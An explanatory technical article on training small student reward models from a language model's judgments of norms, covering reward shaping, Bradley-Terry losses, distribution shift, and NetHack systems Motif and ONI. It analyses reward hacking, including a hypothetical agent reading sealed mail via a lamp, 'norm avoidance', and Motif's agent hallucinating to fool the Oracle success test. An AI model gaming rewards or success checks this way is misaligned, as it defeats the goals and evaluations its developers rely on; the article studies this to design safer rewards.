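# Training small reward models on a language model's judgments of norms

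## How a language model's verdicts become a small reward model

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought in more reward. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent's policy as a mapping from every state it might meet to an action. Designers usually write the reward to describe a task, but a task description leaves out most of what people expect of anyone who carries out the task. One remedy is to have a large language model, the critic, classify each action as acceptable or unacceptable, and to lower the reward for unacceptable ones. The critic is slow and expensive to run, so developers often collect a limited number of its answers and train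 a much smaller model, the student model, to predict them.

Suppose a household agent is tidying a study and finds a sealed letter on the desk, addressed to someone in the house. The agent can put the letter in a tray unopened, or open and read it to learn which drawer it belongs in. The task reward counts correctly filed objects and has no term for privacy, so the agent gets a higher reward by reading the letter. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) introduces its benchmark with nearly the same case, in which an agent clearing a desk should not read a private diary.

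### The combined reward

The usual correction subtracts a norm penalty from the task reward:

$$r = r_{task} - \lambda \cdot f(s,a)$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is a score, say between 0 and 1, for how unacceptable action $a$ is in state $s$, and λ is a number, zero or greater, that the developer picks. Adding a bonus or penalty to the task reward is called reward shaping. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) writes the same sum with a plus sign, because its extra term is a bonus for progress in a game, unrelated to norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes the norm version. It describes an earlier system whose judging component turns a moral judgement into a number and combines it with the task reward.

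λ works as an exchange rate between the task and the norm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filing the letter in the right drawer earns one point more than leaving it in the tray, and that $f$ is 0.9 for reading the letter and 0.05 for the tray. Reading then comes out ahead by 1 − 0.85λ. For any λ below about 1.2 the agent does best by reading the letter; at λ = 2 it does best by leaving it shut. Pushing λ much higher brings a different fault. If the student gives 0.05 to every harmless handling of paper, then at λ = 30 each sheet costs 1.5 points to pick up and earns one point when filed, and the best policy is to leave the desk alone.

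Al Nahian and colleagues ran into this difficulty in small text-based worlds where the short route to the goal broke norms and a longer one respected them. They note that the two rewards may be on different scales, and that adding them can lead the agent to a compromise that neither respects norms nor finishes the task. They got a better balance from policy shaping, which leaves the reward unchanged and re-ranks the agent's possible actions at each step.

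Changing λ cannot fix some faults. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, Wang (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate events in a grid world from −10 to 10 and used the ratings as reward. Breaking a vase got −3 and killing a person −10. On a map where one path ran through ten vases and the other through a person, the vase path totalled −30 and the path that killed the person only −10. Multiplying both totals by λ leaves their order unchanged. The fault lay in reducing GPT-3.5's judgement to a bounded score for each step, because when Wang asked it to compare the two whole paths, it preferred the broken vases. The agent learned to spare the person once these comparisons were used in its training.

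### From verdicts to a student

A critic of this kind reads text, so some procedure has to describe the agent's state and action in words. A simulated kitchen may come with text descriptions. For street-view photographs, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, matched patches of each image to noun phrases and filled in a sentence template. Wording matters a good deal for norms. "Picks up a paper from the desk" and "opens a sealed envelope addressed to Anna" may describe the same movement, but only the second is likely to get a verdict of "no". Al Nahian and colleagues recruited 50 crowd workers to phrase the actions, and kept three phrasings of each, so that their own wording would not decide the result. If the description omits a detail, such as the seal on the envelope, neither the critic nor the student can take it into account.

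Next the developer needs actions to describe, and usually gets them by letting an existing policy act for a while and recording what it does. The student only gets examples of what that policy did, so if the policy never opens a letter, the data contain no opened letters.

The question put to the critic has to include the context on which the norm depends. Wang's critic rated taking a shower as inappropriate in a public space and fine in a private one, and the trained agent avoided the shower in public and went to it in private. When the developer asks the critic to compare two options, their order can affect the answer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, presented pairs of summaries to three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model and then swapped the order. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases and the smallest in 56%. The researchers therefore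 asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

The developer stores each description with its verdict and trains the student on the collection. Training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs is called distillation, a term from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same smaller network made 74 when also trained to match the large network's output probabilities. Lee and colleagues observe that training a reward model on a language model's labels is also distillation. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an industrial use, in a system for recommending products, where a language-model judge's graded judgements are distilled into a lightweight reward model that starts from a copy of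 the judge's weights.

In the last step, the student's score replaces $f(s,a)$ in the combined reward, and the agent trains for as long as it needs without calling the critic again. Zhong and colleagues followed these steps closely, except that they asked GPT-4 whether an action was productive for the task rather than whether it was acceptable, and they used the student to select actions for the policy to imitate instead of as a reward.

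### What the student learns from a yes, and from a comparison

If the critic answers yes or no, the standard training objective is cross-entropy. Let $y$ be 1 when the critic calls the action unacceptable and 0 when it does not, and let $f$ be the student's estimate of the probability of a 1. The loss for one example is

$$-[\,y \log f + (1-y)\log(1-f)\,]$$

which is small when $f$ is close to $y$ and grows without limit as the student becomes confident of the wrong answer. The label can also be soft. Lee and colleagues read off the probabilities that their critic assigned to its possible answers and kept, for instance, 0.6 against 0.4, where a hard label would have recorded a plain win for the first option. With soft labels the loss is lowest when $f$ equals the critic's own probability, so the student can learn that a case is borderline, close to the line where a small change of wording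 or context flips the verdict.

This loss separates acceptable acts from unacceptable ones but ignores how serious a violation is. Reading someone else's letter and reading it aloud to the neighbours are both labelled 1. A soft label does not help, since it records how sure the critic is rather than how bad the act would be. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about their game, where a yes/no classifier gives the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds.

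The other common loss works on pairs. The critic sees two actions and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, assumes that each action has a hidden score $g$ and that the chance of preferring action $a$ to action $b$ depends only on the gap:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g(s,a) - g(s,b))}}$$

Training adjusts $g$ to make the critic's choices probable, by minimizing $-\log P$, where $P$ is the modeled probability that the critic prefers the action it chose over the other. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) counts a tie as half a win for each action. A higher $g$ means a better action, so the penalty is $-g$.

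Comparisons preserve an ordering, including among violations. If the critic ranks reading the letter above photographing it, the student will learn to score reading higher. But the formula contains only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all actions available in a state changes no predicted choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that such a model's score does not measure in absolute terms whether a response is good. Reading the letter may score high only because the data always paired it with something worse.

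How accurate the scores must be depends on how they are used. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can recover the true reward up to an additive constant, and argue that picking the best of several answers requires only the right order. An ordinary yes/no classifier can also supply that order. For a norm penalty, the zero and scale of $f$ matter too, because the combined reward weighs $f$ against task points. If the student's scores carry an arbitrary offset that differs between the study and the kitchen, the agent has a reason unrelated to norms to linger in one of them. Developers who train on pairs therefore have to rescale the scores afterwards and decide where the penalty begins, whereas the yes/no loss builds in that choice.

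### Asking, looking up, predicting

Training a student model is one of three ways to get a verdict for every step. The most direct way is to query the language-model critic about every situation the agent meets, as Wang's agent did. This avoids the errors a student can make in copying the critic's verdicts, and the critic can use the full description of each new situation. However, Zheng and colleagues judge a query per observation infeasible for training runs of millions or billions of steps.

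A lookup table stores each description with its verdict and reuses the verdict whenever the same description returns. This takes little compute, reproduces the verdicts exactly, and can work well when there are few possible descriptions. In the version that Zheng and colleagues built, a description without a stored verdict gets an extra reward of zero and joins a queue for the critic. That default is harmless for a bonus, but with a penalty, every new kind of violation goes unpenalized until its verdict arrives. Because the table needs an exact match, "opens the letter" and "opens the envelope" each need their own verdict.

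The student model's only advantage over the table is that it gives an answer for any description, including ones the critic never saw, but this also lets it make a kind of mistake that the table cannot. Distillation need not lower the quality of the reward. Klissarov and colleagues compared rewards that a language model wrote directly as numbers with rewards from a student trained on its pairwise preferences. The two did about equally well on short web tasks, and the distilled preferences did much better in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. These experiments concern progress on tasks rather than norms. They also switched from numbers to comparisons at the same time as they switched from direct use to distillation, so the result does not show that distillation itself helps.

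### Whose mistake it is

Checking the student against the critic is easy, and checking either of them against the truth is not. With yes/no verdicts there are four possible outcomes, here for the letter:

| | Student agrees with critic | Student disagrees with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Critic is right | Correct: both reject reading the letter | Student error: the critic rejects reading it, the student allows it |
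| Critic is wrong | Inherited error: both allow reading it because the envelope was already open | Uncopied critic error: the critic allows it for that reason, the student rejects it |

The case in the last cell can arise when the critic answers inconsistently. The student then gets contradictory labels for similar cases, and a small model that cannot fit every label may settle on the majority, which can be right where a particular answer was wrong. Hinton and colleagues noted something related when they trained a small network on both the true labels and a large model's outputs. The small network usually could not match those outputs exactly, and erring toward the correct answer helped.

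Agreement is the share of test cases on which the student and the critic give the same verdict, so it rises when the student copies the critic's errors and falls when the student avoids them. Suppose the critic is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the student agrees with it on 950, which is 95% agreement. If all 50 disagreements are on cases the critic got right, the student is right on 850 cases. If all 50 are on cases the critic got wrong, the student is right on 950 and is more accurate than the critic.

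Critics make many mistakes on the kind of judgement the tidying agent needs. Shen and colleagues gave 16 language models scenes in which the surroundings decide whether an action is appropriate, such as starting to clean an empty room or one where people are meeting privately. When choosing the best of three actions, the top model matched the verdict of five human raters 59% of the time. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, repeated the exercise with images and sound, and none of their 12 models scored above 65%. Picking the best of several actions is harder than answering yes or no, and some of the errors in the second study occurred because the models failed to see what was in the room. These figures therefore don't estimate a text critic's error rate on letters, but they do make it unsafe to treat the critic's verdict as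 the truth.

### Why a good test score settles little

Suppose a student agrees with its critic on 999 of 1,000 held-out cases, and in the one exception an agent holds a sealed envelope up to a lamp to read the letter inside. The critic would reject this, but the student, whose training data contained nothing like it, gives it a penalty close to zero. When the agent is trained on the student's penalties, it happens to try this, files the letter correctly and receives almost no penalty, so it does the same with the next letter. By the end of training it handles every letter this way. The student hasn't changed and still scores 99.9% on the test set, but it now misjudges the agent's handling of nearly every letter.

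Distribution shift and reward hacking have both occurred. The actions being judged no longer resemble those the student learned from, and the agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Either can occur alone. Moving the agent to a new house shifts the distribution without any hacking, and an agent can exploit an inherited error in situations the student saw many times. When a student supplies the reward, however, one problem tends to worsen the other, because training the policy to earn more reward moves it away from the old data. Lee and colleagues describe the reward model as going "stale" while the policy trains. Training also makes some of the student's errors easier to notice than others. An action it wrongly allows can become a habit if it earns reward, while a messier desk may be the only sign of one it wrongly forbids, since the agent tends to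 stop taking that action.

An average can hide a gap like this even before any policy gets to work. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the data on which they distilled their digit network. The small network still made only 206 errors on the 10,000 test digits, about 2%, but 133 of them fell on the 1,010 threes, an error rate of 13% on that one digit. (The same experiment gives some comfort. After they raised a single constant that governed how readily the network answered "3", it got 98.6% of the threes right without having trained on one, so a student can pick up more than its examples show.)

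Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, make the general point for language models: training applies the reward model only to outputs of the current policy, so accuracy on other outputs may mislead. They add a second problem, unrelated to distribution shift. Accuracy measures whether the reward model ranks two outputs correctly, not how far apart it scores them. They prove that when a policy's likely outputs receive similar scores, training is slow however accurate the ranking, so a perfectly accurate model can teach more slowly than a much less accurate one. In the combined reward, close scores can also make the penalty too small to change what the agent does. Suppose two students both reject reading the letter and allow the tray, and so agree equally with the critic, but one gives the two actions scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives them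 0.95 and 0.05. At λ = 2, the first student reduces the one-point gain from reading by only 0.04, so the agent still reads the letter, while the second reduces it by 1.8, which is enough to stop the agent from reading it.

Lee and colleagues trained two reward models to judge summaries, rather than norms, using labels from differently worded prompts. One matched held-out human preferences 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%, but the less accurate model produced the better policy. This result fits the theory, though it comes from a single pair of models.

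A more informative check is to have the critic judge the trained policy's own actions and measure how often the student agrees. This would expose the trick with the lamp. It would miss errors the student inherited from the critic, since the critic would repeat them, so finding those requires human judgement of what the agent did. The check can also miss what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, a relative of reward hacking in which an agent games the norms, for example by bringing about the circumstances in which a prohibition no longer applies. If an agent nudges the letter into the waste-paper basket and then reads it as part of sorting the rubbish, the student and critic might both approve every step.

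## NetHack agents: what it costs to judge every step

Some of the clearest figures on how much a student model saves come from the dungeon game NetHack, which a player can lose in minutes and may need tens of thousands of moves to win. Two systems, Motif and ONI, turn a language model's judgments of the game's messages into a reward. The language model judges whether an event, such as finding a hidden passage, is good for the player, not whether anyone would object to it. The two systems' results on how much querying the language model takes apply fairly directly to a norm critic, but applying their evidence on the student's quality needs more care.

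### Motif: gather the opinions, then train

NetHack prints a line of text on about 10% to 20% of its screens, for instance when a door opens or a monster dies. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used these lines as ready-made descriptions of events. They trained ten agents on the game score for a billion steps each, recorded their play at intervals, and drew 500,000 pairs of messages from the recordings. Llama 2 70B, an open language model from Meta, then picked the better message in each pair or declared a tie. The researchers prompted it to write down background knowledge about NetHack and analyse both messages before choosing. If an answer contained no recognizable choice, they asked once more and dropped the pair if that failed too.

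The student was a small network that read messages character by character. It learned the preferences through the Bradley-Terry loss, and the agent then trained on the student's scores without further calls to Llama.

Before using those scores as a reward, the researchers divided each one by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current episode, so a second appearance received an eighth of the first reward and a third appearance a twenty-seventh. Without this division, the agent fell into endless loops. Llama's judgments favoured handling armour and weapons, which is sound advice in NetHack, but the agent's version of the game had no action for it, and the agent kept trying to do things it could not do. The student had copied the critic's judgments correctly, but they didn't fit this environment, and rewarding every repetition in full made this small mismatch enough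 to keep the agent stuck.

Motif also sets every score below the median to zero, to filter out noise. This removes the low scores that a norm penalty needs. The lowest-scoring messages included one about kicking a kitten, one about kicking a little dog and one about attacking a character who isn't a monster. After the cut, these scored zero, the same as a dull message from the lower half.

Motif worked well in NetHack. An agent trained only on the student's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. On the task of reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, an agent trained only on the task reward never succeeded, while Motif's agents made real progress.

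The result closest to norms concerns how often agents killed their own pet. The agent trained on the game score did so in 99.4% of episodes, because killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills. The agent trained on Motif's reward did so in 33.4%, with wide variation between runs. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the difference to human intuition passing from the language model to the agent. It could also be that the second agent had no score to gain from killing the pet, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Any such intuition was easy to override. When Llama was prompted to prefer agents that engage in combat, the game's request to confirm an attack on the little dog was among the messages that rose most in rank.

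### ONI: label, learn and play at the same time

Motif's recordings came from agents trained on the game score, so a developer needs a workable reward before using Motif to get a better one. Zheng and colleagues built ONI to remove that requirement. ONI takes its messages from the agent's own play and runs labelling, student training and policy training at the same time.

One machine runs 480 copies of the game and trains the policy. A second machine runs the critic, usually Llama 3.1 8B. Unlabelled messages go into a queue, and the critic labels the newest first. It adds its labels to a dataset that the student trains on. The games never wait for the critic, so if it falls behind, most messages go unlabelled.

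Labeling the newest message first keeps the labels close to what the policy is doing now, so the student should go out of date more slowly than one trained once on old data. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for simplicity and suggest that labeling the messages the student is least certain about might work better.

Zheng and colleagues tried ONI with a lookup table, a yes/no classifier, and a student trained on pairs, as in Motif. The classifier matched Motif on three of four tasks without the earlier recordings. The pairwise student did no better than the classifier, even though only the student can express degrees of progress. They suspect that their agents did not get far enough in the game for the difference to show.

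Using a small critic saved computation. In Motif's tests, larger versions of Llama 2 had produced better agents, but when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, they saw no significant difference between the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A small model might not work as well for judging norms, because deciding whether taking gold was theft requires more judgement than seeing that finding it helps the player.

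### How long it would take to ask about everything

A full ONI run covers 2 billion steps in 19 to 20 hours. In that time the critic, running on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, labels about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the steps. Taking 19.5 hours as the length of the run, the critic's rate is

$$\frac{810{,}000}{19.5\ \text{hours}} \approx 41{,}500\ \text{messages per hour}$$

and at that rate a verdict on every step would take

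$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}{41{,}500} \approx 48{,}000\ \text{hours} \approx 5.5\ \text{years}.$$

To label every step and still finish in a day, a developer would need about 2,000 of these processors.

The estimate of five and a half years is far too high for NetHack, though, because most screens carry no message and a blank line has to be judged only once. If 10% to 20% of the steps have text, 200 million to 400 million messages are left to judge, which would take 7 to 13 months.

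Most of those messages are repeats. The agent may see the same message about killing a newt thousands of times, and one verdict covers them all. In one pairwise run, Zheng and colleagues kept a list of distinct messages, which stopped growing at about 70,000. The critic could label that many in under two hours. However, the agent in that run failed to learn, so it probably saw less of the dungeon than a competent one would. With the classifier, ONI doesn't ask again about a message that already has a label, so a successful run may produce several hundred thousand distinct messages or more. Even so, the labelling seems likely to take days rather than years.

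The reduction is this large because ONI's critic receives only one line of text, so identical inputs are common and can share one judgment. A norm critic needs more context, such as whose letter is on the desk and who else is in the room. Each added detail makes an exact repeat less likely. If the descriptions are full enough, nearly every step is new, and the estimate rises back towards 5.5 years.

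The number of messages a critic can label per hour also depends on the prompt. ONI's prompt requires the critic to write out its knowledge of NetHack before each label, hundreds of thousands of times per run. A critic that gave only the label would process more messages per hour, but its judgments might be worse.

The student adds very little time by comparison. The system plays about 32,000 steps a second with neither critic nor student, and about 30,000 when the critic labels on its separate machine and the lookup table supplies the reward. Training the student as well lowers this to about 26,000. Over 2 billion steps, the drop from 30,000 to 26,000 adds just under three hours, but every step then gets a score.

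These figures hold for a very small student. While building a comparison method, Zheng and colleagues tried a sentence encoder, a modest language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. On an older processor, it cut the speed from 28,000 steps a second to 1,400, even with the encoder's outputs stored for reuse. Recomputing them each time cut it to about 280. A run of 2 billion steps would take more than 16 days at the first speed and about 12 weeks at the second. Many safety classifiers are larger than a sentence encoder, so a student can need far less computation than its critic and still be too slow for a run like this.

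### The same sum at late-2026 prices

ONI ran its own critic, but a developer can also rent one and pay by the token, the word fragment that language models read and write. Suppose a norm critic reads 500 tokens per question, roughly the length of ONI's instructions, and writes 100, enough for a sentence or two of reasoning and a verdict. Anthropic's product page *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists its small model at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. OpenAI's price list *Flagship models* lists the much larger GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. One verdict then costs 0.01 cents from Haiku and 0.8 cents from Astra.

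| What the critic judges | Verdicts | Time at ONI's rate, one A100 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2 billion | 5.5 years | $200,000 | $16 million |
| Every step with a message | 200–400 million | 7–13 months | $20,000–40,000 | $1.6–3.2 million |
| As many as ONI labelled | 810,000 | 19–20 hours | $81 | $6,480 |
| 1% of that number | 8,100 | 12 minutes | $0.81 | $65 |

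A careful developer would pay less, since Anthropic takes up to 50% off work submitted in batches and up to 90% off prompts that reuse the same text. But according to *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026), users cannot switch off the model's reasoning, and a critic that wrote 1,000 tokens before each verdict would cost five and a half times as much, or $1.1 million to judge every step.

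Prices like these go out of date quickly. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80% three weeks after introducing it (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Willison notes that the previous version of Haiku cost ten times as much per token as the current one. The new version splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens, so the price of processing the same text fell closer to eightfold.

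When verdicts are cheap, there is less reason to train a student for a short run. On the assumptions above, Haiku could judge every step of a million-step run for $100, which is probably less than it costs to build and check a student. At 2 billion steps, a student is still far cheaper, because it needs only thousands or hundreds of thousands of verdicts from the critic instead of 2 billion.

Waiting time is a separate problem that more hardware doesn't remove. In one of Willison's tests, Haiku on its lowest reasoning setting drew a picture in 7 seconds for 0.0936 cents. At list prices, that is about 1,900 output tokens, or roughly 270 a second. A 100-token verdict would take about 0.4 seconds at that speed, or perhaps half a second with network delays. ONI's 480 games normally make about 67 moves a second each. If every move had to wait half a second for a verdict, each game would make only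 two moves a second, and the run would take about 24 days.

A reward can arrive late because the agent needs it only when training updates the policy, not to choose its next move. ONI takes advantage of this by labelling in the background. In policy shaping, the verdict can't be late because it has to change the action before the agent takes it. A fast student therefore has a further advantage in policy shaping, even over a critic that is free to run.

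### Lookup table or trained classifier

If a developer can get a verdict on every distinct message, a lookup table of those verdicts might make the student unnecessary. In NetHack, ONI's table often performed nearly as well as its classifier, though Zheng and colleagues report a modest but consistent lead for the classifier on all tasks. They attribute the table's success to the same few encouraging messages recurring constantly early in the game. They expect the classifier's lead to grow where descriptions vary more, as they do for a norm critic that sees context.

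Some runs threw away most of the critic's labels, keeping a random 10% or only 1%, perhaps 8,000 labels over a whole run. At 1%, the table's performance fell sharply and the classifier's stayed about the same. The table probably held up at 10% because a message whose label was thrown away could return to the queue the next time it appeared, so common messages had many chances to be included. At 1%, too many were still missing. The classifier could generalize to messages it had no labels for. For example, after learning that killing one kind of monster is helpful, it could recognize that killing another kind is helpful too.

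More labels, conversely, brought almost nothing. Zheng and colleagues gave the critic four processors instead of one on two of the tasks. The number of labels about doubled, and performance hardly moved. They conclude that many labels were redundant. Motif points the same way. Klissarov and colleagues cut their 500,000 pairs to about 100,000 with only a small loss, though performance collapsed when they went down to a few tens of thousands. (Their cuts also removed the best or the most unusual games, so they changed the variety of the data along with the amount.)

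Which messages get labels can matter more than how many. ONI's pairwise student failed to learn when the system drew pairs from a list that included each distinct message once, but it learned when common messages appeared in the list as often as they did in play. With 70,000 distinct messages each listed once, a pair has about a 1 in 35,000 chance of including the blank message, which the agent sees more than any other. Zheng and colleagues think the student therefore never learned to score it reliably.

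Sampling by frequency helps the student with ordinary events, but serious norm violations are usually rare, so a sample that mirrors normal play contains few of them. A developer would probably need to sample common events by frequency and add violations on purpose.

These comparisons all use game performance averaged over many episodes, so they reveal little about rare events. A classifier trained on 1% of the labels might misjudge one unusual message in a thousand without noticeably lowering the NetHack score. If that message described the agent reading someone's mail, the same error rate could be unacceptable. The 1% result therefore shows that a student can learn a critic's typical judgments from a few thousand examples, but not how well it copies the borderline ones.

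A classifier like ONI's might copy borderline judgments badly. As training went on, it gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to labeling each message only once, as a yes or no. In the game, they got similar results when they varied the cut-off between yes and no or used the raw score as the reward. But in a norm penalty, such scores would erase the difference between an act that the critic always rejects and one that it rejects six times in ten. Asking several times about doubtful cases, or storing the critic's probabilities, would preserve some of that difference but take more resources per message.

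Zheng and colleagues did test a prohibition of sorts by giving the critic two opposite goals, to collect gold without fighting and to fight without collecting gold. With the lookup table, ONI produced two agents with clearly different habits. A method that needs less computation scored each message by how similar its words were to the goal's. It produced two agents that behaved almost identically, because both goals mention gold and monsters and the method could not account for "never". This is good evidence that a language model's reading of an instruction is preserved when it is converted into a reward. But the forbidden act again earned zero, like any neutral event, so the agent told to avoid gold had no reason to collect it but was not penalized for picking it up in passing.

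### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Motif's strangest result comes from a task that gives the agent 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on the student's reward and the task reward together succeeded about 30% of the time, yet almost never left the first level. No earlier method had made real progress on the task without human demonstrations.

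The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which makes NetHack display monsters as other characters. The agent then approached a monster and waited, without attacking even if the monster attacked first. Eventually the game displayed the monster as the Oracle. The environment tested for success by checking what the neighbouring character looked like, so it counted the task as complete and awarded the 50 points.

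The agent got the 50 points by exploiting a faulty success test in the NetHack environment's own reward, while the student went on scoring messages much as Llama would have. But the student's reward contributed, because agents trained on the environment's reward alone never discovered the trick. They apparently lacked the skills to survive long enough and win the necessary fight, which agents learned from Motif's reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own produce bad behaviour when an agent pursues their sum.

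The combined reward for a norm-following agent is also a sum, so the same thing could happen there. Checking the student against the critic would not reveal the problem, since their judgments could match completely. A norm penalty would not have stopped this agent either, because eating a dead mold broke no obvious rule.

Changing the prompt did stop the cheating. To test how sensitive Motif was to wording, the researchers wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning. It used the word "messages" instead of "descriptions" and told Llama to comment on its uncertainty. With the resulting reward, the agent went down through the dungeon and looked for the Oracle as intended. But the two prompts had produced about equally good agents on the ordinary score task, so a developer who tested them only on that task would have had no warning that one of them would lead to cheating on another.

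Fixing the success test is more dependable. Klissarov and colleagues made a version of the task in which success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating, and Motif still solved it, though less often.

The episode also makes other results on this task harder to interpret. Agents trained on the opinions of Llama 2 70B reached the Oracle far more consistently than those trained with the smaller versions, which looks like a benefit of a better critic. But if most of those successes were hallucinations, the better critic mainly led agents to hack the task more reliably. Zheng and colleagues kept the task in their experiments knowing that agents can hack it, and it is the only one on which ONI's classifier fell short of Motif. ONI's agents may have played worse, or they may have used yellow molds to hack the task less often.

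## Language Feedback Models and NormPredictor: copying step-by-step feedback

Motif and ONI both use the student's score as a reward. In Zhong and colleagues' Language Feedback Models (2024), the student instead judges whether the agent's own actions help complete a task, and the agent learns to imitate the ones judged helpful. NormPredictor (2026) deals with norms directly, and its student provides written advice before the agent acts.

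### Marking the useful steps

Zhong and colleagues used three benchmarks in which an agent follows written instructions: ALFWorld (chores in a simulated kitchen), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and Touchdown (finding a place in Manhattan from street-view photographs). They first trained each agent to imitate several thousand demonstrations. They then let it attempt the tasks, split the records into 20-step windows, and asked GPT-4 whether the agent was on the right track and, if so, which steps had helped. Any step missing from GPT-4's list counted as unproductive.

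The student was the 770-million-parameter version of FLAN-T5, an open language model from Google. It learned to predict GPT-4's marks one step at a time. GPT-4 marked each step after seeing the whole window, but the student had to judge each step without seeing later ones.

GPT-4 could write up to 100,000 tokens per benchmark, not counting the much longer descriptions it read. Zhong and colleagues set the same limit for a rival method, in which GPT-4 named the next action and the agent imitated it.

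### Imitating approved steps instead of maximizing a reward

Once the student is trained, the agent attempts the tasks again and the student evaluates every step. The agent then trains to reproduce only the original demonstrations and the steps for which the student gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". The agent isn't trained to seek the action the student would score highest, which limits how far it can exploit the student's mistakes.

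In the sealed letter example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the agent puts the letter in the tray 50% of the time, reads it 2% of the time and otherwise does something useless. The student rightly approves the tray, wrongly approves reading, and rejects the rest. Of the approved actions, 2 in 52 are readings, so an agent that imitates them perfectly will read the letter about 4% of the time. Another round changes nothing, since the student approves both remaining actions. An agent that instead maximized the combined reward would end up reading nearly every letter, because reading earns an extra task point and almost no penalty.

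Imitation also doesn't credit an action for what the student approves later. Reward maximization does, so an agent trained that way can learn to bring about situations that the student misjudges.

This protection has limits. If the student approved reading and rejected the tray, reading would be the only approved action and would come to dominate the agent's behavior. The agent also can't learn a good action that it never tries, so the method needs a decent starting policy. And a filter that checks only for progress will approve harmful shortcuts. In the first version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues warn that such a filter might encourage an agent to climb unsafely over a table to reach the sofa sooner.

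Many other systems use step-level judgments as rewards despite the greater risk. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes several, including one that scores each step of a mathematical argument so that a model can learn even when it rarely reaches the right answer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) lists reward hacking and biased labels among the problems of using step-level rewards with agents.

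### Poor agreement with GPT-4, better agents

Zhong and colleagues measured agreement by F1, which combines precision (the share of steps the student approved that were on GPT-4's list) and recall (the share of steps on the list that the student approved).

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's agreement with GPT-4 (F1) | 93.2 | 83.7 | 43.9 |
| Tasks completed after demonstrations only | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
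| After imitating actions GPT-4 named | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| After imitating steps the student approved | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| After one more round in the test environments | 74.6% | 49.3% | 62.8% |

The student's approvals helped the agent on all three benchmarks. Asking GPT-4 for actions made the agent worse on two of them, most of all on ScienceWorld, where a typical step has about 1,900 plausible actions. Having more actions makes it harder to pick the right one, but no harder to check one the agent has already taken.

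For the last row, the agent practised in the test environments using only the student's feedback, with no further help from GPT-4. It gained 10.5 points on ALFWorld, so the student's judgments carried over to kitchens the student had not trained on. But some of the gain may have come from the practice itself, since the experiments do not include an agent that imitated all its own steps without filtering them.

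Touchdown is the odd case. Its student agreed least with GPT-4, yet its agent improved by 2.2 points before the extra round, against 1.5 and 1.3 on the other benchmarks. (The completion rates before and after varied by 0.3 to 0.6 points between runs, so the ranking of these gains means little.)

How bad an F1 of 43.9 is depends on how common productive steps were in the test data. If their share is $p$, a student that approves everything scores

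$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Always answering yes would give an F1 score of 66.7 on evenly split data, which is higher than the Touchdown student's 43.9. Zhong and colleagues split their training and validation data evenly, but do not say whether they did the same for the data behind the F1 scores. They present the scores as evidence about new environments, which suggests a separate test set. In ten Touchdown windows of up to 20 steps that they checked by hand, GPT-4 had listed 27 steps, or about one in seven if the windows were full. At that rate, always answering yes would score only about 24, so the student's 43.9 would mean that it had learned something.

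A filter with a low F1 can still be useful, because F1 weights precision and recall equally, while imitation depends mainly on precision. Suppose 200 of 1,000 steps are productive. A student that approves 64 steps, 58 of them correctly, has an F1 of 43.9, and so does one that approves 620 steps, 180 of them correctly. But 91% of the steps the agent imitates would be productive with the first student, compared with 29% with the second. The published figures aren't enough to tell which of these the Touchdown student resembled.

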